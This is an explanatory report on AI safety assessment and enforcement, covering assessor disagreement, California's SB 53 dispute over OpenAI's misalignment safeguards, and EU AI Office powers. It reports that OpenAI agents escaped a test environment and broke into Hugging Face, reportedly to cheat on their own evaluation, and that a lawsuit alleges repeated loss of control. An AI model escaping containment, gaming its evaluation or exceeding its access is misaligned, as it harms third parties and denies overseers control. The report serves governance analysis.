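Real assessments might produce more agreement or less. An assessor can normally ask the provider to explain an unclear passage, which these experts couldn't do. But a real file is much longer and has to satisfy many articles at once.

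#### Two assessors and 30 security scores

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a smaller test in which two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by one level in 11 more. The measured agreement depended partly on how disagreements were weighted. Kappa was 0.58 when the penalty grew in proportion to the size of the disagreement and 0.73 when it grew with the square of the size, which makes small disagreements count for less.

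The assessors disagreed most when documents described a control but there was nothing else to inspect. For example, a company's documentation might mention a security scan that its software doesn't require anyone to run before a release. One assessor could give credit for the description while the other required proof. Management-system auditors often face the same choice.

#### Safety cases, frameworks and online checkers

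Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want. An outside team reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters (doubts that could undermine the argument). Two reviewers took separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two reviewers would independently reach the same verdict.

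*LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating such reviews, notes that difficulties such as limited knowledge of a system can also lead reviewers to concentrate on presentation. If so, several reviewers might agree because the document they all read was well written.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but warned that many of them are hard to measure objectively. In the later study by Stelling and colleagues, one researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. The team discussed differences until few remained, and its description of the method gives no agreement score from before those discussions. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can look for ones they would change. It also disclosed that its organisation, SaferAI, helped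 G42 write the framework that came third.

Stelling and colleagues' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues considered only the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also considered other safety work, so they didn't necessarily disagree about the evidence. Stelling and colleagues' one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is also too small to mean much. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so three such changes for Google DeepMind would put it ahead of Meta.

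Small companies may get their first interpretation of the EU AI Act from a free online compliance checker. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, and collected 48 reports by running six scenarios through eight of them. They found inconsistent and irreproducible results. Many reports did not establish whether the user was the system's provider or only its deployer (the organisation using it), although the two have different duties. The tools also covered the Act's risk classification better than its requirements on data and robustness, which a developer would need to turn into tests.

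### Reliability and validity

An assessment is reliable if it gives the same answer when it is repeated or done by another assessor, and valid if it measures what the requirement is about. If every developer had used the easier format of the virology test on o1 and o3, they would have got comparable results but all missed the improvement.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their grades, which reflect whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. Ten graders might all give a company a high score for defining a capability threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model.

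Marino and colleagues also tested language models as assessors. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on all but seven of the 120 excerpts. This shows only that the model can reproduce the median opinion of three experts who often disagreed. Another model, o3-mini, scored above the median on 54% of the excerpts and below it on 2%. An assessor that was always too lenient by the same amount would be perfectly consistent but would give every provider too good a result.

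Low agreement still suggests low validity. When one expert gives a file a score of 1 and two others give it a 5, at least one of them must be badly wrong. Nobody can yet say which, because regulators and courts have not applied the high-risk requirements to real cases.

Safeguards are even harder to judge than capabilities. According to GovAI's June 2026 report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to tell whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Most evaluations focus on the model's own safeguards and leave out parts of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. A refusal rate is easy to measure consistently, but a model that refused every biology question would score 100% even though it couldn't help a medical student.

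### When variation is useful

Some variation is justified. A model that can search the web and run laboratory software needs tests that a text-only model doesn't. Versions of the same model with different safeguards also need separate assessments.

One test can also detect problems that another misses. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, recommend several complementary techniques for analysing very uncertain events. Suppose each of two tests detects 80% of dangerous models, and their misses are independent. A company that uses both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous models, instead of the 20% it would miss with only one.

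This calculation supports using several tests on the same model, but much of the variation described above is between companies. If one company uses only the first test on its model and a competitor uses only the second on a different model, each still has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. The competitor benefits from the first company's test only if it can learn enough about the test to copy it, but the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined contained no sample questions and no full account of the testing conditions.

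| Observed difference | Does the defence cover it? |
|---|---|
| Tests that suit a model's tools or users | Yes |
| Several kinds of evidence about one model | Yes, unless they share the same weakness |
| Different formats of one benchmark | Only if the developer explains the effect or also reports a common format |
| Different baselines for uplift | Mostly not, since attackers have the same alternatives whichever company is testing |
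| Different attackers in the definition | Only where different people can use the models |
| Missing human scores or confidence intervals | No |
| Strict and lenient assessors | No |

The most serious difference that the defence doesn't cover is probably in which attackers companies consider. A company that sells only to approved laboratories has a reason to worry less about novices, but two companies that sell to the general public have no such reason to differ, because the same people can use both models. Someone looking for dangerous help can try each model, so the company with the laxest definition of an attacker may determine how much help is available.

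## What happens when a developer's reading of its own safety framework is disputed?

A company can usually ignore outsiders who think it has misread its own safety framework, but that is harder when the law requires it to follow the framework. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026. About five weeks after it took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking both its framework and the law. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous.

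### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) applies to frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties below apply to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | What the law requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
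| Framework | Large developers must write, publish and comply with one | The developer chooses the content |
| Changes | A yearly review; publication of any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Nobody has to approve the change |
| New models | A report at or before release; large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the results | The developer may redact trade secrets and security details |
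| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Critical safety incidents | A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Most categories require actual harm |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, depending on severity | Only the Attorney General can sue for them |

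The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the risks of using its models internally. The developer therefore has to explain how it sets thresholds, but it chooses the thresholds itself.

The good-faith exception covers only statements. If a company sincerely and reasonably misreads its framework, omits a required safeguard, and announces that it has complied, the announcement isn't a violation, but the omission is. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill added this exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

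Read literally, the rule on changes would let a company drop an inconvenient commitment on 1 March, release a model on 2 March, and publish the new text with its reasons on 31 March. The company would have to justify the change, but the law contains no test of whether the justification is good enough.

Violations inside a company can also be hard to detect. Large developers regularly send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but those summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

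### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had High capability but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

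Under the Preparedness Framework, a High cyber rating calls for several safeguards. One group protects against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or evading controls. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it checked activity only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

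In the card, OpenAI also wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability needed misalignment safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework.

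The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI rejected the group's interpretation and said it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

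The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, and should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation by early December.

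### Comparing the two readings with the text

The disputed requirement is in a table in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Each row gives a capability threshold, the risk it creates and the corresponding safeguards.

| Part of the framework | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| The safeguards for High cyber capability include misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The critics' |
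| The neighbouring description of the risk refers to models that bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area | Mostly the critics' |
| The column of safeguards has the heading "guidelines", but the disputed line begins with "Require" | Neither clearly |

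The wording favors the critics. The list of safeguards already includes conditions, since it requires protection against misuse only for external deployment and protection against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be another condition, it could have said so in the same line.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that its reading fits the framework's purpose. The framework describes two dangers from High cyber capability: outsiders could use the model to launch more attacks, or the model could get around OpenAI's own monitoring and test environments. Misalignment safeguards mainly address the second danger, which the framework links to long-range autonomy. A model that soon gets stuck without human help is less likely to escape.

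However, the separate entry on long-range autonomy weakens OpenAI's interpretation. On its most natural reading, that entry already requires a misalignment safeguards report for an autonomous model with High capability in any tracked area, including cyber. If the disputed line also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little. OpenAI could answer that a report is different from the safeguards it describes, or that the framework repeats itself.

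Long before the dispute, at least one outsider had read the framework as the critics later did. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably". The critics' reading was therefore foreseeable, but even a careful reader was not certain of it.

OpenAI's interpretation also depends on a finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Some evidence supported this finding, as the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage cyber operations. But in OpenAI's own simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts. In the system card, OpenAI interprets the model's performance across the scenarios as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on difficult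 cyber tasks over tens of hours.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. A model that works well alone for long periods can still fail these tasks because it lacks a particular skill, and success at short tasks doesn't show that a model can complete a long attack.

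The weakest part of OpenAI's position is that it treated similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It rated the model High in cyber because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability. If OpenAI had applied its cautious cyber rule to autonomy, it would have needed stronger evidence to omit the safeguards, even on its own reading of the framework.

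### The Hugging Face incident and the "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

The incident revived the February dispute. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His argument is strong for the July models, which reportedly worked on their own for days, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same in February.

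Critics also argued that the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought a "plain reading" supported this. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. When Fortune put that question to OpenAI, the company didn't answer it, but promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

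Johnston conceded that it was unclear whether the flaws used in the incident satisfied the framework's words "of all severity levels". The phrase might require a model to show that it can exploit the most severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker control over the core of an operating system. It could also mean that a model is able to exploit flaws at every level, whether or not it did so in a particular incident.

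The definition's other condition, which covers whole attacks, doesn't contain this phrase. The critics could rely on that condition instead, but they would still have to show that Hugging Face was a hardened target and that the strategy was novel. OpenAI later applied the Critical rating to a different model, Astra, so that decision didn't settle the question for the models in the July incident.

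SB 53 also fit the incident poorly. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury, or the harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that a breakout fits this category, but the meanings of "deceptive" and "materially" would both be open to dispute.

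In August, OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face even if they caused neither physical injury nor $1 billion in damage, but it would not settle who interprets a company's framework.

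### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

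The state claims that the July attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state still has to prove these allegations.

The caption doesn't cite SB 53, but the law could still have a role in the case. As Lecher (2026) explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. A claim that a practice is unlawful can rest on a breach of another law. SB 53 also expressly leaves existing legal duties and remedies in place.

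The older laws offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. It is seeking civil penalties as well. A nuisance claim focuses on the danger to the public, so the state could in principle win on that claim even if OpenAI had followed a weak policy perfectly. A claim that OpenAI misled people would instead require the court to compare what the company promised with what it did.

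OpenAI responded that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said that since the incident it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. It also said it would continue to work with the Attorney General's office. Later improvements may affect what a judge orders, but they don't show whether the earlier controls were adequate.

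Four private organisations tried a similar legal route in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which asked the same court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties, but it is less clear whether a private group could rely on a breach of SB 53 to seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law.

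The US Federal Trade Commission has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in October 2026.

### Who resolves an ambiguity, and what counts as fair notice

SB 53 gives no agency the job of interpreting a developer's safety framework, so the developer resolves any ambiguity itself before a release. The Attorney General can disagree afterwards and sue, and a judge would then decide. Gallagher objects in the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body can settle these disputes before a model ships.

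In contract disputes, courts may interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, partly because that party could have made it clearer. Applied to a safety framework, this rule would favour the developer's critics. But a safety framework isn't a contract with the public, so a judge wouldn't have to apply the rule.

OpenAI might prefer to be compared with a government agency. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges may sometimes defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own regulation, provided the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading isn't merely a convenient defence of something the agency has already done. OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, before the Midas Project made its allegation, which helps its case a little. But it published the interpretation only after the High rating had made the wording matter, and it was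 interpreting a restriction on its own conduct.

OpenAI could also argue that it lacked fair notice. American courts generally don't let the government punish people under a rule that didn't make clear what it required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator hadn't warned them that brief expletives or nudity could break its indecency rules.

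That argument is weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself. OpenAI could have revised its framework at any time, while the broadcasters had no power to rewrite the regulator's policy. The system card also shows that OpenAI knew about the stricter reading by the day of the release. The company could have followed that reading until it amended the text, or published an amendment with its reasons and accepted the criticism.

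OpenAI could fairly argue that if a court always chose the strictest reading, a badly placed phrase could create a duty that nobody at the company intended. A judge could instead ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the framework before the release. The critics probably have the better case on that test, although the neighbouring reference to autonomy leaves some doubt. The judge could also find a violation but impose a small penalty for an honest mistake, because SB 53 ties the amount to the violation's severity.

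SB 53 requires courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. Those purposes include transparency, which would be hard to achieve if a company could publish a framework that appears to mean one thing and later rely on a different meaning. But it isn't clear that this requirement also applies to interpreting the framework, which the company wrote.

### Whether enforcement rewards vague promises

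Suppose two companies review their models' internal activity a day after it happens. One promised monitoring that could stop a harmful action immediately, while the other promised "appropriate monitoring". The first has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million. The second probably hasn't, though its models are no safer. A lawyer advising either company would therefore have a reason to recommend the vaguer wording.

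Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The compliance framework defined risk levels but, according to Gallagher, attached no binding safeguards to them.

OpenAI now has a similar arrangement. Its Frontier Governance Framework is its framework under SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework remains its own approach and can go beyond the legal requirements. In the newer document's section on safety measures, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and includes no equivalent of the disputed line on misalignment. A dispute like February's would be harder to bring under that wording.

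This doesn't prove that either company was trying to avoid liability. OpenAI also needed a document that satisfied the EU's Code and used SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The penalty is also tiny for companies of this size. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.00014% of the company's value. Bad publicity or a court order to change its practices would probably matter more to the company.

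OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may be worded too loosely to enforce. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that it doesn't guarantee any practices for reducing risk. Their claim is hard to reconcile with a line in the framework that begins with "Require", but the framework also lets OpenAI's leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on safeguards.

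More precise wording would prevent some disputes but not all of them, because people can still disagree about which models a clear numerical limit covers. Gallagher describes an xAI framework from August 2025 that prohibited the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

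California's lawsuit could make vague promises less attractive, because a company can mislead people with a general assurance that its testing is safe, even if it never specifies a safeguard. But the state would still find it easier to prove that a company broke a promise to block harmful actions immediately than to prove that its monitoring wasn't "appropriate". A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, unless the law also requires a minimum level of detail.

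## What can the EU AI Office check and penalise?

An EU regulator can demand a developer's evidence, test its model and impose a fine, whereas California's Attorney General has to go to court to enforce a developer's safety framework. Member states and the European Commission share enforcement of the AI Act, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), but only the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office.

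These providers have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate such a model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

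### The powers in force since August 2026

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can do so if the provider's information isn't enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for the model's weights, its source code and every kind of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. On paper, these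 powers stop the provider from deciding what the evaluators can see.

Article 93 covers corrective measures. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but oddly doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the most drastic measure has the fewest conditions, though a court would be unlikely to accept a recall without strong evidence.

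Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The Commission can impose these fines for breaching the Act, mishandling an information request, refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure. Article 101 sets the same cap for all four, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap for withholding information or access.

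The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and, under the implementing regulation, allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, if the evidence at first sight shows an infringement, the Commission can act before it opens fine proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market.

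### What a provider gains by signing the Code

Article 55 gives providers three ways to show that they comply.

| Route | Legal effect | What the provider has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Code | The provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance | That it did what the Code requires |
| Follow a harmonised standard | The Commission presumes compliance with the duties the standard covers | That it met the standard |
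| Do neither | None | That it has "alternative adequate means of compliance" |

A company that complied with a harmonised standard would be presumed to conform, and the AI Office would have to rebut that presumption. Following the Code gives a company an accepted way to present its case, but the Office still decides whether the case succeeds, although some commentary treats the Code and a harmonised standard as equivalent. No harmonised standard seems to cover the duties of frontier model providers yet, so for now none of them benefits from the presumption.

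A signatory that skips one of the Code's measures does not automatically breach the Act. It loses an easy way to demonstrate compliance, but can still argue that it met Article 55 by other means.

Companies that haven't signed the Code, of which Meta is the best known, have the same duties under Article 55 and must persuade the Commission that their own methods meet those duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest that these companies compare their methods with the Code and explain the gaps. Christoph notes that, under the same guidelines, non-signatories can expect more information requests and have to give more detail, while signatories receive more trust. The Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, though Article 101 doesn't specify whether a broken commitment should count against a company.

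### Enforcement up to early December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without risking a fine, but the AI Act makes no such exception.

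The AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). A Commission spokesman told AFP that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Mätzler infers from the questions that the Office expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk models, written their documentation, and either signed the Code or complied in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The full questionnaire is not public, so it is unclear whether the Office asked companies to justify their risk limits or only to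 supply them.

Some developers received no request in August because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This fits the general approach the Commission describes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which calls technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

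According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests followed the Hugging Face incident and a separate one in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

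Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, partly because it excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of the two OpenAI models was unreleased, but Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models are available in the EU (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

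By early December, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that formal proceedings could open that month or slip into January. The Commission does not appear to have made any formal finding against a general-purpose model provider or fined one.

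The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports an earlier parliamentary answer that gave more than 140 staff for the whole office and more than 40 for its safety unit. The figures of 36 and more than 40 probably describe the same unit at different times or count its staff differently. Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

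### How one definition can decide whether a duty applies

The AI Office can investigate an incident only if it hears about it, and Article 55 requires providers to report only "serious incidents". OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident met the Act's definition of a serious incident, but that future incidents may not.

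The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Losing control of a model and hacking another company are not on the list of reportable harms. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and copies files from a hospital's supplier. If the files contain patients' names, the provider probably has to report the incident, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If they contain only the answers to a benchmark, nobody has died, no infrastructure has failed, and it is doubtful that copying a file counts as serious harm to property. The provider could conclude that it has nothing to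 report, even though its controls failed in the same way. The second case is plausible because, according to Stan, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation.

The Code partly closes this gap. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. A non-signatory could rely on the Act's narrower wording, but staying silent in a doubtful case would give it little legal protection, because the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out.

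### Three hypothetical findings

The three companies in this table and all their figures are invented. Each has signed the Code and sells a systemic-risk model in the EU.

| Finding | What happened | What the Commission has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Company A tested its model for dangerous uses but kept no record of the tests | The Act requires the record, and A doesn't have it |
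| Criterion not followed | Company B's framework rules out release if a model succeeds in more than 20% of 50 simulated network attacks. The model succeeded in 13 (26%), and B released it without further safeguards | What the criterion meant, that the model exceeded it, and that the release breached Article 55 |
| Criterion too lax | Company C uses the same test with a limit of 80%. Its model succeeded in 30 attacks (60%), and C released it | That the limit allowed too much risk, and that C should have known |

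#### The missing document

Company A is the easiest case. The Act requires technical documentation for systemic-risk models to describe how the provider evaluated them and any adversarial testing it did. The AI Office can request this record, wait for the deadline and find that it doesn't exist, without judging whether the model is dangerous. Because the duty comes from Article 53, the Commission can also order A to write the missing document. If A invents a record and presents it as an old one, it has supplied misleading information, which is a separate ground for a fine.

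The case would be weaker if only the Code required the document, because A could then argue that other records show compliance with the Act equally well.

#### The criterion that the company didn't follow

In California, Company B's failure to follow its framework would be a violation in itself. The AI Act contains no such rule, so the Commission has to connect the failure to the duty to mitigate systemic risks. B has made this fairly easy by stating in its framework that it considers the risk above 20% unacceptable, and the Code lets a company proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

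B could dispute what its criterion meant, as OpenAI did in February. It could also argue that the result was bad luck, since a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would still succeed in 13 or more of 50 attacks about 19% of the time. The Commission could reasonably reply that the criterion refers to the test result, and that the Code requires a safety margin because results are uncertain, so doubt about the true rate was a reason to delay the release.

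#### The criterion that is too lax

Company C has every document and followed its own rule. The AI Office could repeat the test, but getting 60% again would only confirm C's result. The disagreement is about whether a model that succeeds in 60% of these attacks is too dangerous to sell with C's safeguards.

To prove that it is, the Office would have to estimate how many attackers would get past the safeguards, how often they would succeed against real networks with active defenders, and how much damage they would do. Suppose it predicts 40 additional serious attacks a year in the EU, while C's experts predict four. Both estimates depend heavily on guesses about criminals. Even if everyone agreed on 40, neither the Act nor the Code states how many attacks are acceptable. Company B's limit is evidence that a stricter one is feasible, but C could respond that B is overcautious or has weaker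 safeguards.

The Office might do better to challenge C's reasoning than the limit it chose. Measure 4.1 requires C to justify its criterion, and the justification may contain a mistake that an outsider can demonstrate. For example, if C assumed that attackers would give up after one failed attempt, the Office could show that they can easily try again. But a company with good lawyers and a careful safety team could write a justification with no such mistake and still choose a limit that most people would find alarming.

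Under Article 93, the Commission could also get around this problem by turning C's vague duty into a specific one. If its evaluation of the model raised a serious and substantiated concern, it could request specific safeguards without proving that C had broken the law. If C refused, the Commission could fine it. That case would resemble Company A's, since the Commission would only need to show what it had requested and what C had failed to do. However, C could challenge the request in court, and the requirement would apply only to C.

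The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests it may start with the easier kinds of case. It opened proceedings against X within months of the first duties taking effect in August 2023. Its first fine, €120 million in December 2025, concerned X's misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had not yet decided then whether X had properly managed the risk of illegal content.

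### Using the "state of the art" duty

The best legal argument against Company C may be that its methods fell short of the state of the art. The Office could then compare C with other companies and rely less on arguments about how much harm is acceptable. If four competitors test their models on networks with active defenders and allow weeks for each attack, while C uses undefended networks and a one-hour limit, the Office has a basis for calling C's testing inadequate. The Office can also make this comparison better than any outsider, because it receives signatories' unredacted frameworks and can request the rest.

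However, "state of the art" in Article 55 applies to how a provider evaluates a model, not to how much risk it accepts. C could run state-of-the-art tests and still apply its limit of 80%. The Code extends the duty to risk modelling and estimation, which would help the Office if C had never tried to convert its test score into expected harm, but the extended duty still wouldn't set a maximum for the risk a provider may accept.

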